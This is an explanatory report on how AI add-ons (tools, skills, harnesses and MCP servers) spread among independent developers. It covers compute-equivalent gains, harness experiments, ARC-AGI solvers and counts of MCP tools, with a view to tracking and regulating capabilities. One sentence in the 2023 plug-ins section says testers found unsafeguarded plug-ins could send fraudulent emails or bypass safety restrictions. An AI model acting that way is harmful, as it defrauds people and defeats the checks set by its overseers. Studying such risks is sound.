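# How AI add-ons spread among independent developers, and what this means for tracking, pausing and regulating dangerous capabilities

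## What an add-on is and how it reaches other developers

An AI add-on is a reusable component that changes what an AI system can do without retraining its underlying model. Examples include web search, a folder of instructions for preparing a tax return, and a program that keeps notes from one conversation for the next. Developers can write add-ons cheaply, and the people who copy them often run them on models that neither they nor the original developers built. Add-ons matter for policy because many proposals for regulating AI base their assessments of risk on the computing power used to train a model. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, points out that training compute becomes a worse guide to capability when users can improve a model after its release. Researchers measure such an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute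 would have to grow to match it.

### Inside the weights and outside them

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts using vast amounts of text. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model uses the same ones to answer every question. They roughly capture grammar, chemistry and the habits of good programmers, but they don't contain this morning's stock count at a kitchenware shop or any way of looking it up. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the announcement of an early add-on system, says that a language model by itself can only "emit text", and that acting on that text takes another process.

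Suppose the kitchenware shop sets up an assistant. Its *base model* is the trained model underneath, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The *harness*, which many writers call a *scaffold*, is the software around the model. It supplies the model's context (the text the model works from at a given moment), runs its tool calls and controls when it tries again or stops. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, is a harness. A *tool* is a function outside the model that the model can call through the harness, such as a search of the shop's stock database.

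A *skill* is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the assistant loads when a task calls for it. For example, a skill might explain how a particular shop handles refunds. A *memory module* stores information from earlier work and returns the relevant parts later, so that a customer who has given her new address doesn't have to repeat it. An *adapter* is a small file of extra weights for a model whose own weights are available. It might make a downloaded model write product descriptions in the shop's house style. Someone has to train the adapter, but the model's own weights don't change. An *agent* is a model in a harness that can take several actions in a row towards a goal, such as chasing unpaid invoices.

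People use the word "harness" loosely. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) proposes four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation, an interface to tools, active management of the context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model obeying it. Macedo compares the model to a draft horse and the harness to the tack that ties it to the cart. The definition deliberately does not require a particular model or any retraining.

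A working harness can be small. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them for programming. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has roughly 100 lines of Python, yet its makers report scores on a standard coding test in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The scores are all self-reported and come from different models and dates, so they can't be used to rank the harnesses, but they suggest that one competent programmer could build a basic one that works.

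### One tool call

The owner of the shop types a question: how many blue kettles do we have left?

1. The harness sends the model the question, along with a short description of each available tool. One entry gives a name, `stock_lookup`, a sentence on its purpose, and the input it needs, which is a product name.
2. The weights hold no such figure, so the model outputs a structured request in place of an answer: run `stock_lookup` for "blue kettle".
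3. The harness picks out the request and queries the database, which returns 41.
4. The harness adds the 41 to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, so that the figure is now part of its context.
5. The model writes that 41 blue kettles remain. Or it outputs another request, perhaps for the supplier's current price, and the harness goes round again.

Anthropic's guide for developers, *How tool use works*, says that "the model never runs anything on its own." In the most common arrangement, the developer's software runs the tool, and the model receives only the tool's description and result, not its code. A developer can therefore add a new tool without changing the model. The company that hosts the model can see the requests and results that pass through its service, but the tool itself may run on a computer that the company has never had access to. Web search is one exception,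 because Anthropic offers a version that it runs on its own servers.

How well an add-on works can depend partly on the model's weights, though. Anthropic trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used the company's own tool formats for editing files, running commands and a few other common operations. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom ones that do the same job. A developer who moves a tool to another company's model may lose some of that reliability.

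### From an author to a stranger

The history of one skill, *Planning with Files*, shows each step by which an add-on reaches other developers. It starts with Ji's (2025) essay *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, which sets out what his team learned from building Manus, a commercial agent. In *Planning with Files*, OthmanAdi credits that essay as the basis for the free skill. The skill addresses a common weakness of agents, which lose track of their original goal during long jobs and lose their to-do list when their context is reset. Its instructions tell the agent to keep its plan, findings and progress in three separate text files, reread the plan before major decisions, and write down every error.

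Adi published the folder on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. He says it "blew up in less than 24 hours". Other developers can find it in a registry, a public site for finding and installing tools or skills, and install it with one command, which puts the folder where their agent looks for skills. Adi lists Claude Code, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and "40+ agents" as compatible, so the same text works with products from competing companies.

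Other people then made altered copies of the skill. Adi's page links to five of them, including one that handles several projects at once and another that interviews the user before it plans. A contributor with the user name waynelee2048 supplied a Traditional Chinese edition. The user name doesn't reveal the contributor's country, but a developer in Taipei can now install the skill without reading English or writing to Adi.

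Other developers republished it. skills.sh's *Planning with Files* (2026), a registry entry, lists a copy in another developer's collection, first seen on 22 January 2026, with about 1,200 installs. vadimcomanescu's *Planning with Files* (2026) rewords the instructions for a collection of Codex skills and shows 7 installs. skills.sh's *othmanadi/planning-with-files* listed 3,700 installs of the original in late February, plus 1,700 of a variant. By June, an independent directory page, Claude Code Marketplaces' *othmanadi/planning-with-files*, showed 25,100 installs across Adi's four skills. The two sites may count differently, and an install does not necessarily mean regular use, so these figures don't give a reliable growth rate.

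The evidence that the skill helps is weaker than the evidence that it spread. OthmanAdi reports that agents passed 29 of 30 checks with the skill and 2 of 30 without it. But he ran the test himself, and one of his measures was whether the agent had followed the three-file pattern, which an agent without the skill had no reason to do. The blind comparisons are better evidence, and the version with the skill won all three, but that is a small sample.

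*GitSkills* (2026) notes that developers copy skills between repositories (the project folders on GitHub) without formal review, and *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) reports that registries do not track how the resulting clones are related. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) used the dated edit histories of skill files to trace 2,193,119 adoptions across GitHub and found that a few repositories were the source of almost all copies. These were not the repositories with the most stars, GitHub's public mark of approval. Seddik built a model that ranks repositories for review, and estimates that checking its top 100 would stop 14.9% of the later copying of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 repositories with the most stars. Monitoring GitHub in this way could help modestly, but it would miss copies that people keep on their own machines.

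### What speeds an add-on up and what holds it back

The speed comes mostly from having no training run to wait for. Ji recalls that earlier in his career, when teams had to retrain a model for each new task, one iteration often took weeks. A developer writing a skill can edit a text file and try again. The main file usually holds a header with a name and description, a body of plain-language instructions and, in 78% of cases according to *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, some code. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly compares skills to the early web, where anyone could view a page's source, copy the clever part and adapt it. It contrasts them with custom GPTs, the packaged assistants in OpenAI's store, which people can use but cannot easily open up or alter.

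Common interfaces let the same add-on work in many harnesses. Of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined, nine accept skills in the same file format. Eight support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools. An author who writes to either format can reach most of these harnesses without negotiating with anyone.

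Poor quality probably limits the spread of add-ons more than anything else. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on GitHub, finds that maintainers mostly refine and complete the skills' instructions, while verification, recovery from failure and security remain underdeveloped. Potential users have no good way to judge a skill except by trying it, as the O'Reilly essay concedes.

Money and access to a good model matter too. Willison (2026) quotes Jeremy Daer of the software company 37signals, who says that cheap, fast models can manage a skill that uses an online service through a ready-made command-line program. If the model has to compose the raw requests itself, only expensive models succeed, and they use a great many tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. Daer finds this acceptable for a one-off job but "a disaster" for an agent doing repetitive work. A free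 skill can therefore be costly to run, and a person without access to a strong model may get nothing from it. Someone also has to know how to install the harness, connect the accounts and notice when the output is wrong.

### Access, copies and ideas

When people say that an AI capability has spread, they may mean that more people can use a model. Users can reach a *hosted model* only through its provider's service, so the provider can monitor its use and cut users off. Anyone can download and run an *open-weight model*, and its developer cannot take back the downloaded copies.

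They may instead mean that copies of an add-on have spread. If Adi deleted his repository, the altered versions and installed folders would still work. When a provider closes a customer's account, it disables any add-on the customer was running on its hosted model, but only until the customer connects the same files to a different model.

An add-on can also spread as an idea that other people rebuild. Adi, for example, worked from a published essay. Companies do this too. Barbaste and colleagues compared successive versions of the same harnesses over about three months and found that Codex had adopted, word for word, Claude Code's vocabulary for hooks, the points at which users can insert their own commands.

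Another case began on 31 March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). In *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (2026), a developer says he woke at 4 a.m. to the news, rebuilt the core features in Python and published them before sunrise. A copy of the project's page is on a Chinese code-hosting site. The developer had the leaked code to hand, so his work was closer to translation than to independent invention, and his own account is the only evidence given for the timing. Still, deleting the leaked files would not have removed his rewrite.

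### Plug-ins and free agents in 2023

Almost from the start, add-ons reached developers by both controlled and uncontrolled routes. On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced plug-ins that let ChatGPT fetch current information, run computations and use services such as Expedia and Instacart. It admitted developers and users gradually from a waitlist, partly because its testers had found that plug-ins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails or bypass safety restrictions. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* dates the release of Auto-GPT to a week later and that of BabyAGI to 2 April. Both were free programs that ran a model in a loop and were designed to pursue a goal with little human help. Yohei Nakajima, the investor who wrote BabyAGI, was new to GitHub and told Fortune (2023) he was surprised when other developers began running his code. Auto-GPT passed 100,000 GitHub stars on 21 April,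 according to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*. Three developers with day jobs saw the excitement and released AgentGPT, which ran in a web browser and was easier for people without technical skills to use. VentureBeat reported that it had over 280,000 users in nine days.

A reviewer for Tom's Hardware tried Auto-GPT and BabyAGI and could not find one practical task that they did properly, because the models' mistakes compounded as the agent continued. In June 2023, *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF* (Willison, 2023) relayed an admission by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that plug-ins had not yet shown product-market fit, meaning that too few people wanted them. The stars and user counts had reflected people's curiosity about these tools. But a developer can run an old harness with a better model as soon as one appears, so the failures of 2023 are weak evidence about the same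 designs three years later.

Auto-GPT and BabyAGI ran on OpenAI's hosted models. OpenAI could have cut off their users' access to those models, but it could not recall the programs. A more dangerous add-on in the same situation would raise three questions. Can anyone see it spread? Can anyone stop it once copies exist? And who is legally responsible: the developer of the model, the author of the add-on, the site that listed it, or the person who combined them?

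## How much add-ons raise what a model can do

An add-on for arithmetic and an add-on for web research raise scores on different tests, and ten points on one test may be much harder to gain than ten on the other. To compare such improvements, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated the compute-equivalent gains of techniques that improve a model after its main training. They sorted the techniques into five kinds:

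- *Tools*, such as a calculator or a web browser.
- *Prompting*, which changes the text that goes into the model, for example by adding solved examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning.
- *Scaffolding*, meaning harnesses, including those that run agents.
- *Solution choice*, in which the model produces many answers and some procedure picks one.
- *Data*, meaning better material for fine-tuning, a short extra round of training.

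The data techniques change the model's weights, so they aren't add-ons in the sense used here. Some of the tool techniques aren't add-ons either, because researchers had to train the models of that period to call tools. The distinction affects who can use an improvement, since anyone can copy a prompt or a harness, but fine-tuning requires the weights or a provider that offers it as a service.

### Training compute as a yardstick

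Suppose a model trained with an amount of compute C scores 60% on a test, and an add-on raises the score to 70%. The scaling curve relates scores to training compute for models of the same family without the add-on. If that curve reaches 70% at 8C, the compute-equivalent gain is 8C / C = 8.

One of the survey's estimates uses the same method. Lightman and colleagues trained a second model, a verifier, to rate candidate solutions to maths problems. They improved it by having people check every step of the solutions it learned from, whereas the earlier method checked only the final answers. This raised scores by about 8 percentage points. Under the earlier method, a model with roughly 200 times the training compute scored 72%, against 52% for the smaller one. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, 200 times the compute adds 20 points, so a gain of 8 points is equivalent to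 multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), which is again about 8.

Few of the original papers tested enough models to draw a curve of performance against training compute, so Davidson and colleagues often looked for a small model with the technique that beat a larger one without it. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that could call a calculator, a search engine and three other tools, outscored GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those questions the tools helped at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute. Toolformer showed no significant gain on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

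| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Retrieving similar text from a database | over 43 on one word-prediction test, lower on others | under 3.3% | up to 1.1 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
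| LATS, an agent that explores many sequences of actions | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
| A verifier that picks from 100 solutions | over 26 on a maths test | about 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. Running costs could rise steeply. A company that answers millions of questions a day may not be able to pay 200 times as much for each, but someone who needs a single good answer can, because the total is still tiny compared with the roughly $50 million that Davidson and colleagues give for the compute behind GPT-4.

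### Where the yardstick fails

A compute-equivalent gain can be large because the technique is good or because extra training compute does little to raise scores on the test. Minerva, a maths model, combined fine-tuning on scientific papers with majority voting, in which the model answers a question many times and submits the most common answer. On one maths benchmark, a straight-line fit to the scores gives a gain of 1,200,000. Davidson and colleagues themselves call some of the Minerva figures implausibly high.

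The choice of models can also inflate a gain. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size. This made extra compute look less useful than it was, which inflated the estimate. The same calculation gave smaller gains with data from a newer set of models. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their technique does well.

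The gain from some add-ons can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of extra training. Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and the resulting agent planned and carried out chemical syntheses. A language model without add-ons can't operate a pipetting robot however long it is trained, so there is no larger model to compare the agent with. This gap in the measure matters because add-ons that let a model do something entirely new may be the most worrying kind.

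Researchers also can't simply multiply the gains from several techniques to get their combined effect. The developers of AlphaCode, a programming system, added six techniques to a model one at a time. The model's solve rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, but three of the six steps lowered it slightly. A smaller model with all six techniques still beat the larger one with none, which had taken about six times as much compute to train.

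Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate but more in the overall pattern. Based on that pattern, a cheap technique could often improve performance on the tasks it targeted as much as a several-fold increase in training compute would. If an add-on improves arithmetic as much as 20 times the training compute would, the model still doesn't gain the general abilities of one trained with that much compute.

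### METR's work on GPT-4 agents

The survey relied on other people's results, but in March 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported its own experiment. Evaluators need to know how much a model might improve after they have tested it, because other people will keep working with it. Trying to find out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and METR tried to measure how much a modest amount of it would improve a model's performance.

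The researchers assembled 195 tasks they had not used in their earlier development work. An agent might have to repair a broken server, solve a programming puzzle, copy a simple web game from its behaviour, or estimate a quantity without looking anything up. It could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what an efficient solution should need.

In the first test, the agent stayed the same and the model changed. The agent was basic, with no tools beyond running commands and Python code. It was tested with three versions of GPT-4: the raw model straight from its main training, the version OpenAI released in March 2023, and the June update. OpenAI's additional training between the raw model and the June update raised the success rate from 5% to 30%.

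Then they kept the June model and changed the agent. They adopted OpenAI's format for tool calls and added tools for browsing, editing files, handling images and structuring the agent's reasoning. Finally, they had the model propose eight actions at every step and a second model, which they had trained on 8,947 human ratings, choose among them. Together, these changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%. Each figure has a margin of error of 6 points, and the gain was not statistically significant.

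OpenAI's extra training raised performance about three times as much as METR's work on the agent did, and about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR tentatively concluded that outsiders can't easily make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it competently for this kind of work. A poor harness can even lower performance. Auto-GPT, a free agent that was popular in 2023, did noticeably worse on these tasks than the basic agent with the same model.

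The comparison may be unfair in both directions. The researchers spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw GPT-4, which probably made OpenAI's training look more valuable than it was. In the other direction, they could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and they didn't try several obvious techniques. The tasks also weren't mainly tests of dangerous abilities, where OpenAI may have left more room for improvement.

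### Which parts of a harness help

Two years later, in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model improve a harness with little human involvement. They started with GPT-5.4 and a harness whose only tool was the command line. Another instance of GPT-5.4 read the records of failed tasks, edited the harness's files and predicted which tasks each edit would fix. The next round of tests showed whether the predictions were right, and the system undid edits that hadn't worked. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line jobs, from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's own harness, Codex, scored 71.9% in the same comparison.

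The researchers then ran an ablation, a test of what each part of a system contributes. They added one improved component at a time to the original harness.

| Component added | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 69.7% |
| Memory | 75.3% |
| Tools | 73.0% |
| Middleware | 71.9% |
| System prompt | 67.4% |
| All four | 77.0% |

The memory held twelve lessons about awkward cases, such as how to package source files. The main tool was an extended command line that also brought up relevant hints from nearby files. The middleware, software that sits between the model and its actions, forced one last check before the agent could finish. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's context, was 79 lines of general good practice.

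A fall from 69.7% to 67.4% is about two tasks out of 89, so it is weak evidence that the system prompt hurt performance. It is somewhat better evidence that general advice adds little to a model this strong. Barbaste and colleagues cite the ablation because reading source code had led them to the same emphasis on tools, middleware and memory.

The components also interfered with each other. The individual gains from the three that helped add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3. On the 30 hardest tasks, memory alone reached 63.3% and the full harness 53.3%. Lin and colleagues think that several components led the agent to run the same checks, which used up its time. The model that edited the harness predicted about half of the tasks that its edits fixed, but only 11% of those that they broke.

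The researchers then attached the finished harness, unchanged, to models from three other families. DeepSeek's V4 Flash rose from 51.7% to 61.8%, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus from 56.2% to 62.5%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 36.5% to 41.6%. This matters for the spread of add-ons because a harness that one company's model had written for itself was also useful to people running competitors' models.

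The gain was much smaller on other tasks. The system had improved the harness on the same 89 jobs that produced the scores above, so some of the seven-point gain may come from fitting the harness to those jobs. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of 500 software repairs, the success rate rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two more tasks. The harness also used 12% fewer tokens there, which is a useful saving.

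### A strong model builds for a weak one

The largest recent gains come from an experiment in which strong models wrote harnesses for a weaker one. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used questions that test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. The answers to some depended on whether a character had noticed a change in her surroundings. Others involved beliefs about other people's beliefs, nested up to four levels deep, or asked what someone moving around a house was probably trying to do.

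A builder model received 195 sample questions with their answers and a way to call the target model. It could write any software around the target, test it on the samples and revise it. The researchers then ran the finished software on the full set of 3,900 questions, with the target's weights unchanged throughout.

They carried out 72 runs, 57 of them with GPT-5.4-mini as the target. That model scored 0.488 out of 1 with a plain prompt. With a harness it averaged 0.763, an uplift of 0.275, and it beat the plain-prompt score in every run. The best harness, which GPT-5.5 wrote, reached 0.912, an uplift of 0.423. The full-sized GPT-5.4 scored only 0.619 without a harness, so on these questions a good harness raised the score more than switching to the bigger model did. A harness that people had designed for such questions scored slightly higher, at 0.939.

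Much of the gain came from ordinary code that answered questions in place of the target model. In BigToM, one of the four question sets, the answer usually depends on whether the character saw the change. The builders wrote this as a rule, and GPT-5.5's harnesses got every question in the set right. Across the runs that kept the necessary records, harnesses that settled more questions by code or fixed rules tended to score higher. One harness from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 settled every question that way and scored 0.879, so the target, GPT-5.4-mini, can have contributed very little.

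The whole system therefore improved on a narrow family of questions for which the builder had seen worked answers, but GPT-5.4-mini itself did not become much better at understanding people. For many practical purposes this makes no difference, since users care whether the answer is right. But a harness full of rules about BigToM won't help with anything else, and one mistake in those rules could shift a score by tens of points.

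The experiment also suggests how developers could keep a capability after losing access to a strong model. They might use GPT-5.5 to build a harness, then go on running it with a cheaper model. GPT-5.4-mini also improved without a stronger model's help, averaging about 0.68 with harnesses it wrote for itself.

### Outside teams and the ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests show more clearly what outsiders can add, because the ARC Prize Foundation checks the leading scores on puzzles that entrants haven't seen. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with at most two guesses. In one puzzle, a person might see little spaceships with particles at the exhaust end and realise the particles must move to the nose.

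Johan Land, an independent researcher, built a solver for these puzzles over several months in late 2025. He trained no model. As Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes it, the solver calls OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through their ordinary services. The leaderboard stood as follows when the foundation announced his result on 3 February 2026:

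| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Land's solver | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Poetiq's system, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | 45.1% | $77.16 |

Poetiq, another outside team, built a system that refined the answers of Gemini 3 Pro and beat Google's own Deep Think at less than half the cost. In his summary, Land describes the 54.0% as the score of a standalone model, but his table lists Poetiq as the author of that entry.

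His solver works in two stages. In the first, it collects up to 29 attempts at a puzzle: eight from models that read the grids as text, ten from models that look at a picture of them, and eleven from models that write a program to transform one grid into the other. The methods vary because, on a puzzle that the models usually get wrong, the most common answer is no use, and the solver needs a few attempts that take a different approach. Land drew the pictures slightly inaccurately because exact ones gave worse results, possibly by leading the models to count cells instead of looking at shapes. If the early attempts agree, the solver stops there to save money.

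In the second stage, three GPT-5.2 judges work in parallel. Each receives all the attempts with their full reasoning, between 30,000 and 80,000 tokens, and picks the two answers most likely to be right. It may also combine parts of several attempts into a new answer. Each judge gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, and the two answers with the most points become the solver's guesses. On the 167 test grids of the public puzzles, this solved seven more than a majority vote would have. The judges can't solve a puzzle if no attempt comes close, as with the spaceships, where all 29 attempts were wrong.

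GPT-5.2 made most of the attempts and did all of the judging, so the fairest baseline is that model on its own. The solver scored 20 points higher at about 20 times the cost, though some of that cost came from retries because OpenAI's service was unreliable during the test. The result is more trustworthy than most in this field because the solver was scored on puzzles that were new to it, and it did nearly as well on them as on the public ones Land had used to tune it. He has also released the source code, so other developers can put newer models into it.

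Land submitted his solver on 15 December 2025. He says that by the time he wrote the paper, newer models had narrowed its lead at a fraction of the cost. He expects a fixed design such as his to add less and less to the best single model.

The successor test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into small interactive environments, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two scores that OpenAI's new flagship model received on the same day in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model the same way, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, which control what information the model can still see during a long session.

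The base model was the same, so the 37-point gap does not reflect progress over time. The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with another company's model, while the 99.9% shows what a user could achieve with Astra if the user can get the same context features.

### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

A sceptic could accept all these results and still expect add-ons to matter less each year, because laboratories train useful tricks into their models. In 2022 users had to prompt a model to reason step by step, whereas GPT-5.2 has a setting for how much it reasons. A better model also makes fewer mistakes for an add-on to correct.

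Qian and colleagues found some support for this when five of their builders wrote harnesses for both GPT-5.4-mini and a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy rose from 0.488 to 0.750, and Gemini's rose from 0.761 to 0.871. The harnesses lowered Gemini's accuracy in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and question set, but never lowered GPT-5.4-mini's. They call this pattern a "headroom law" because the gain depends on how much room the model has left to improve.

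Part of the law is arithmetic, because a model that already scores 0.98 can't gain more than 0.02. The two models look much more alike if we count the share of errors that the harnesses removed, which was about 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini. But nearly all of Gemini's improvement came from BigToM, the question set with the shortcut. Its average gain on the other three sets was about 0.01. So the sceptic's case still holds after this correction, at least for these questions.

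Land reports that his solver did worse when he gave the models a template for their reasoning or had them refine an answer repeatedly, because the models' attempts became too similar. The 79 lines of general advice in *Agentic Harness Engineering* didn't help either. A strong model may already know most of such advice.

The counterargument is that stronger models can use add-ons that weaker ones can't. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2023 that solved examples in the prompt helped large versions of GPT-3 a lot but small ones only a little, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. The three outside models in the study by Lin and colleagues fit this pattern better than they fit the headroom law. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the lowest starting score, and so the most room to improve, yet it gained the least. Perhaps a model has to reach a certain level of ability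 before it can follow a complicated harness, though three models are too few to be sure.

Land's judging stage also depends on a model that can read tens of thousands of tokens of other models' reasoning and find the flaw. Davidson and colleagues had suspected that majority voting and similar ways of choosing an answer were one-time gains with little room for improvement. Two years later, a more capable model made Land's better method possible.

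Stronger models also write better harnesses. When Qian and colleagues raised Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, the average score of the harnesses it wrote for GPT-5.4-mini rose from 0.711 to 0.856. So better models speed up the supply of add-ons, even as they reduce the need for some old ones.

Astra's two scores are the hardest evidence for the sceptic to explain. Astra is among the strongest models, yet changing its harness removed almost all of its remaining errors on a test that the foundation had released only six months earlier. However, OpenAI designed the features that made the difference, and an independent developer, who would know the model less well, might not have found them.

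The sceptic is probably right about any one add-on on any one test, and simple advice seems to lose its value first. But that doesn't mean add-ons as a whole are fading, because once models do well on a test, researchers move to a harder one, where there is more room for improvement and developers build something new. Even a short-lived add-on can matter a great deal. In early February 2026, no laboratory's model on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard came within 18 points of Land's solver at any price, and he had built it alone from models that other people could use too.

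## The Model Context Protocol and the worldwide count of agent tools

A skill is easy to move between agents because it is mostly text, which any agent can read. A tool is harder to move because it is a program, like the kettle shop's `stock_lookup`, and somebody has to write the code that connects it to each harness. Without a common standard, every pairing of an application with a tool needs its own connector, so 10 applications and 100 tools need 10 × 100 = 1,000 connectors. With a standard, developers implement it once for each application and once for each tool, which makes 10 + 100 = 110 implementations.

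A standard lets the developer of the 101st tool write one implementation instead of ten connectors. If she had to write all ten, she would probably write only the one for the most popular application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is now the dominant open standard of this kind.

### How a server announces its tools

An MCP *host* is the AI application, such as Claude Code. An MCP *server* is a small program that offers one or more tools, often by connecting to an external system such as a database or web browser. The host communicates with servers through components called *clients*. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes two standard messages that clients send to servers. The first, `tools/list`, requests a list of the server's tools. The server replies with a specification of each tool, giving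 its name, the form of input it accepts and usually a plain-language description. The host passes these specifications to the model. When the model requests `stock_lookup` for "blue kettle", the client forwards the request to the shop's server in the second message, `tools/call`, and the server returns the result.

These messages don't depend on which company trained the model. The server's author has to describe the tool clearly, and any model that can read the description and write a structured request can use it. Users download some servers like any other program and run them on their own computers. Others run on the machines of the company that offers them, and that company can switch them off.

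Most large agent developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now support MCP (Stein, 2026). An outsider can therefore supply a feature to several companies' users before the companies do. On 5 December 2024, within weeks of MCP's release, someone published an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar on GitHub. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its chat product in April 2025, and OpenAI followed in August.

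### What the tools are worth to a model

*OSWorld-MCP* (2025) compared how well agents did computer tasks through the screen alone and with MCP tools as well. For most models, the tools raised accuracy and reduced the number of steps. Having access to the tools sometimes helped even when none of them was useful for the task. The researchers suggest that seeing the available tools helped the model rule out irrelevant approaches.

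A longer list of tools can also make a model perform worse. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Luna 100 tasks from an existing benchmark, with about 15 tools available for each, and counted a task as passed if the answer met at least 75% of its requirements. The model passed 61 tasks. When they added 50 random tools to each list, it passed 54. When they sorted the tools into a tree by function, so that the model could discard whole branches before choosing, it passed 70 tasks with the original tools and 66 with the 50 extra ones.

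With 30 extra tools, though, the model passed 64 tasks with either arrangement, more than it passed with the shorter plain list, so differences of a few tasks may be noise. The gain of 12 tasks on the longest lists is larger, and it suggests that finding the right tool is part of the problem. A developer with access to a million public tools still has to pick the few that go into the model's context.

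### Counting the tools

Developers publish many MCP servers openly, so researchers can count them. For the UK AI Security Institute study *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) searched GitHub for projects that mentioned an "mcp server" and had at least one star, then added the listings of Smithery, a large registry. This produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects without a clear list of tools, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove documentation and unrelated code. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, about nine per server.

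To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to download records from NPM and PyPI, the sites from which programmers usually install JavaScript and Python packages. The main changes were these:

| Measure | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | 4,888 (January 2025) | 177,436 (February 2026) |
| Monthly downloads of servers | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million (February 2026) |
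| New servers with detected AI assistance | 6% (January 2025) | 62% (February 2026) |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 (February 2026) |

The number of tools grew 36-fold in thirteen months, and monthly downloads grew about 175-fold. MCP was only two months old at the start, so growth is unlikely to continue at that rate. The data may slightly understate how fast the number of tools grew. Stein dated each tool by the day its server first appeared, but took the tool lists for older servers from October 2025, so tools added to those servers in the meantime are dated too early.

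The figures for AI assistance come from traces that coding agents leave on GitHub, such as a line naming Claude Code as co-author or a settings file for Cursor. A project counts as AI-assisted if it has at least one trace in its first month, so the percentages include servers that people wrote mostly without AI. The series ends a month earlier, at 55% in January 2026, in *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's blog post on the same study.

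The method also misses a lot of AI use, including code that developers paste in from a chatbot, which leaves no trace. In a check of 197 projects, a commercial detector classified the introductory pages of 85 as AI-written. Stein's method had found signs of AI assistance in only 24 of those 85. The two methods don't measure quite the same thing, since a developer may write the code by hand and use a chatbot only for the introduction.

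The UK AI Security Institute infers that the supply of human developers no longer limits how fast new tools appear. That is probably true of writing the code, but people still have to decide what is worth building and fix a server when the service behind it changes.

### What the download counts miss

A download records an installation, but it doesn't show whether an agent ever called the tool or whether the call worked. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect tools that developers are trying out rather than ones they rely on every day.

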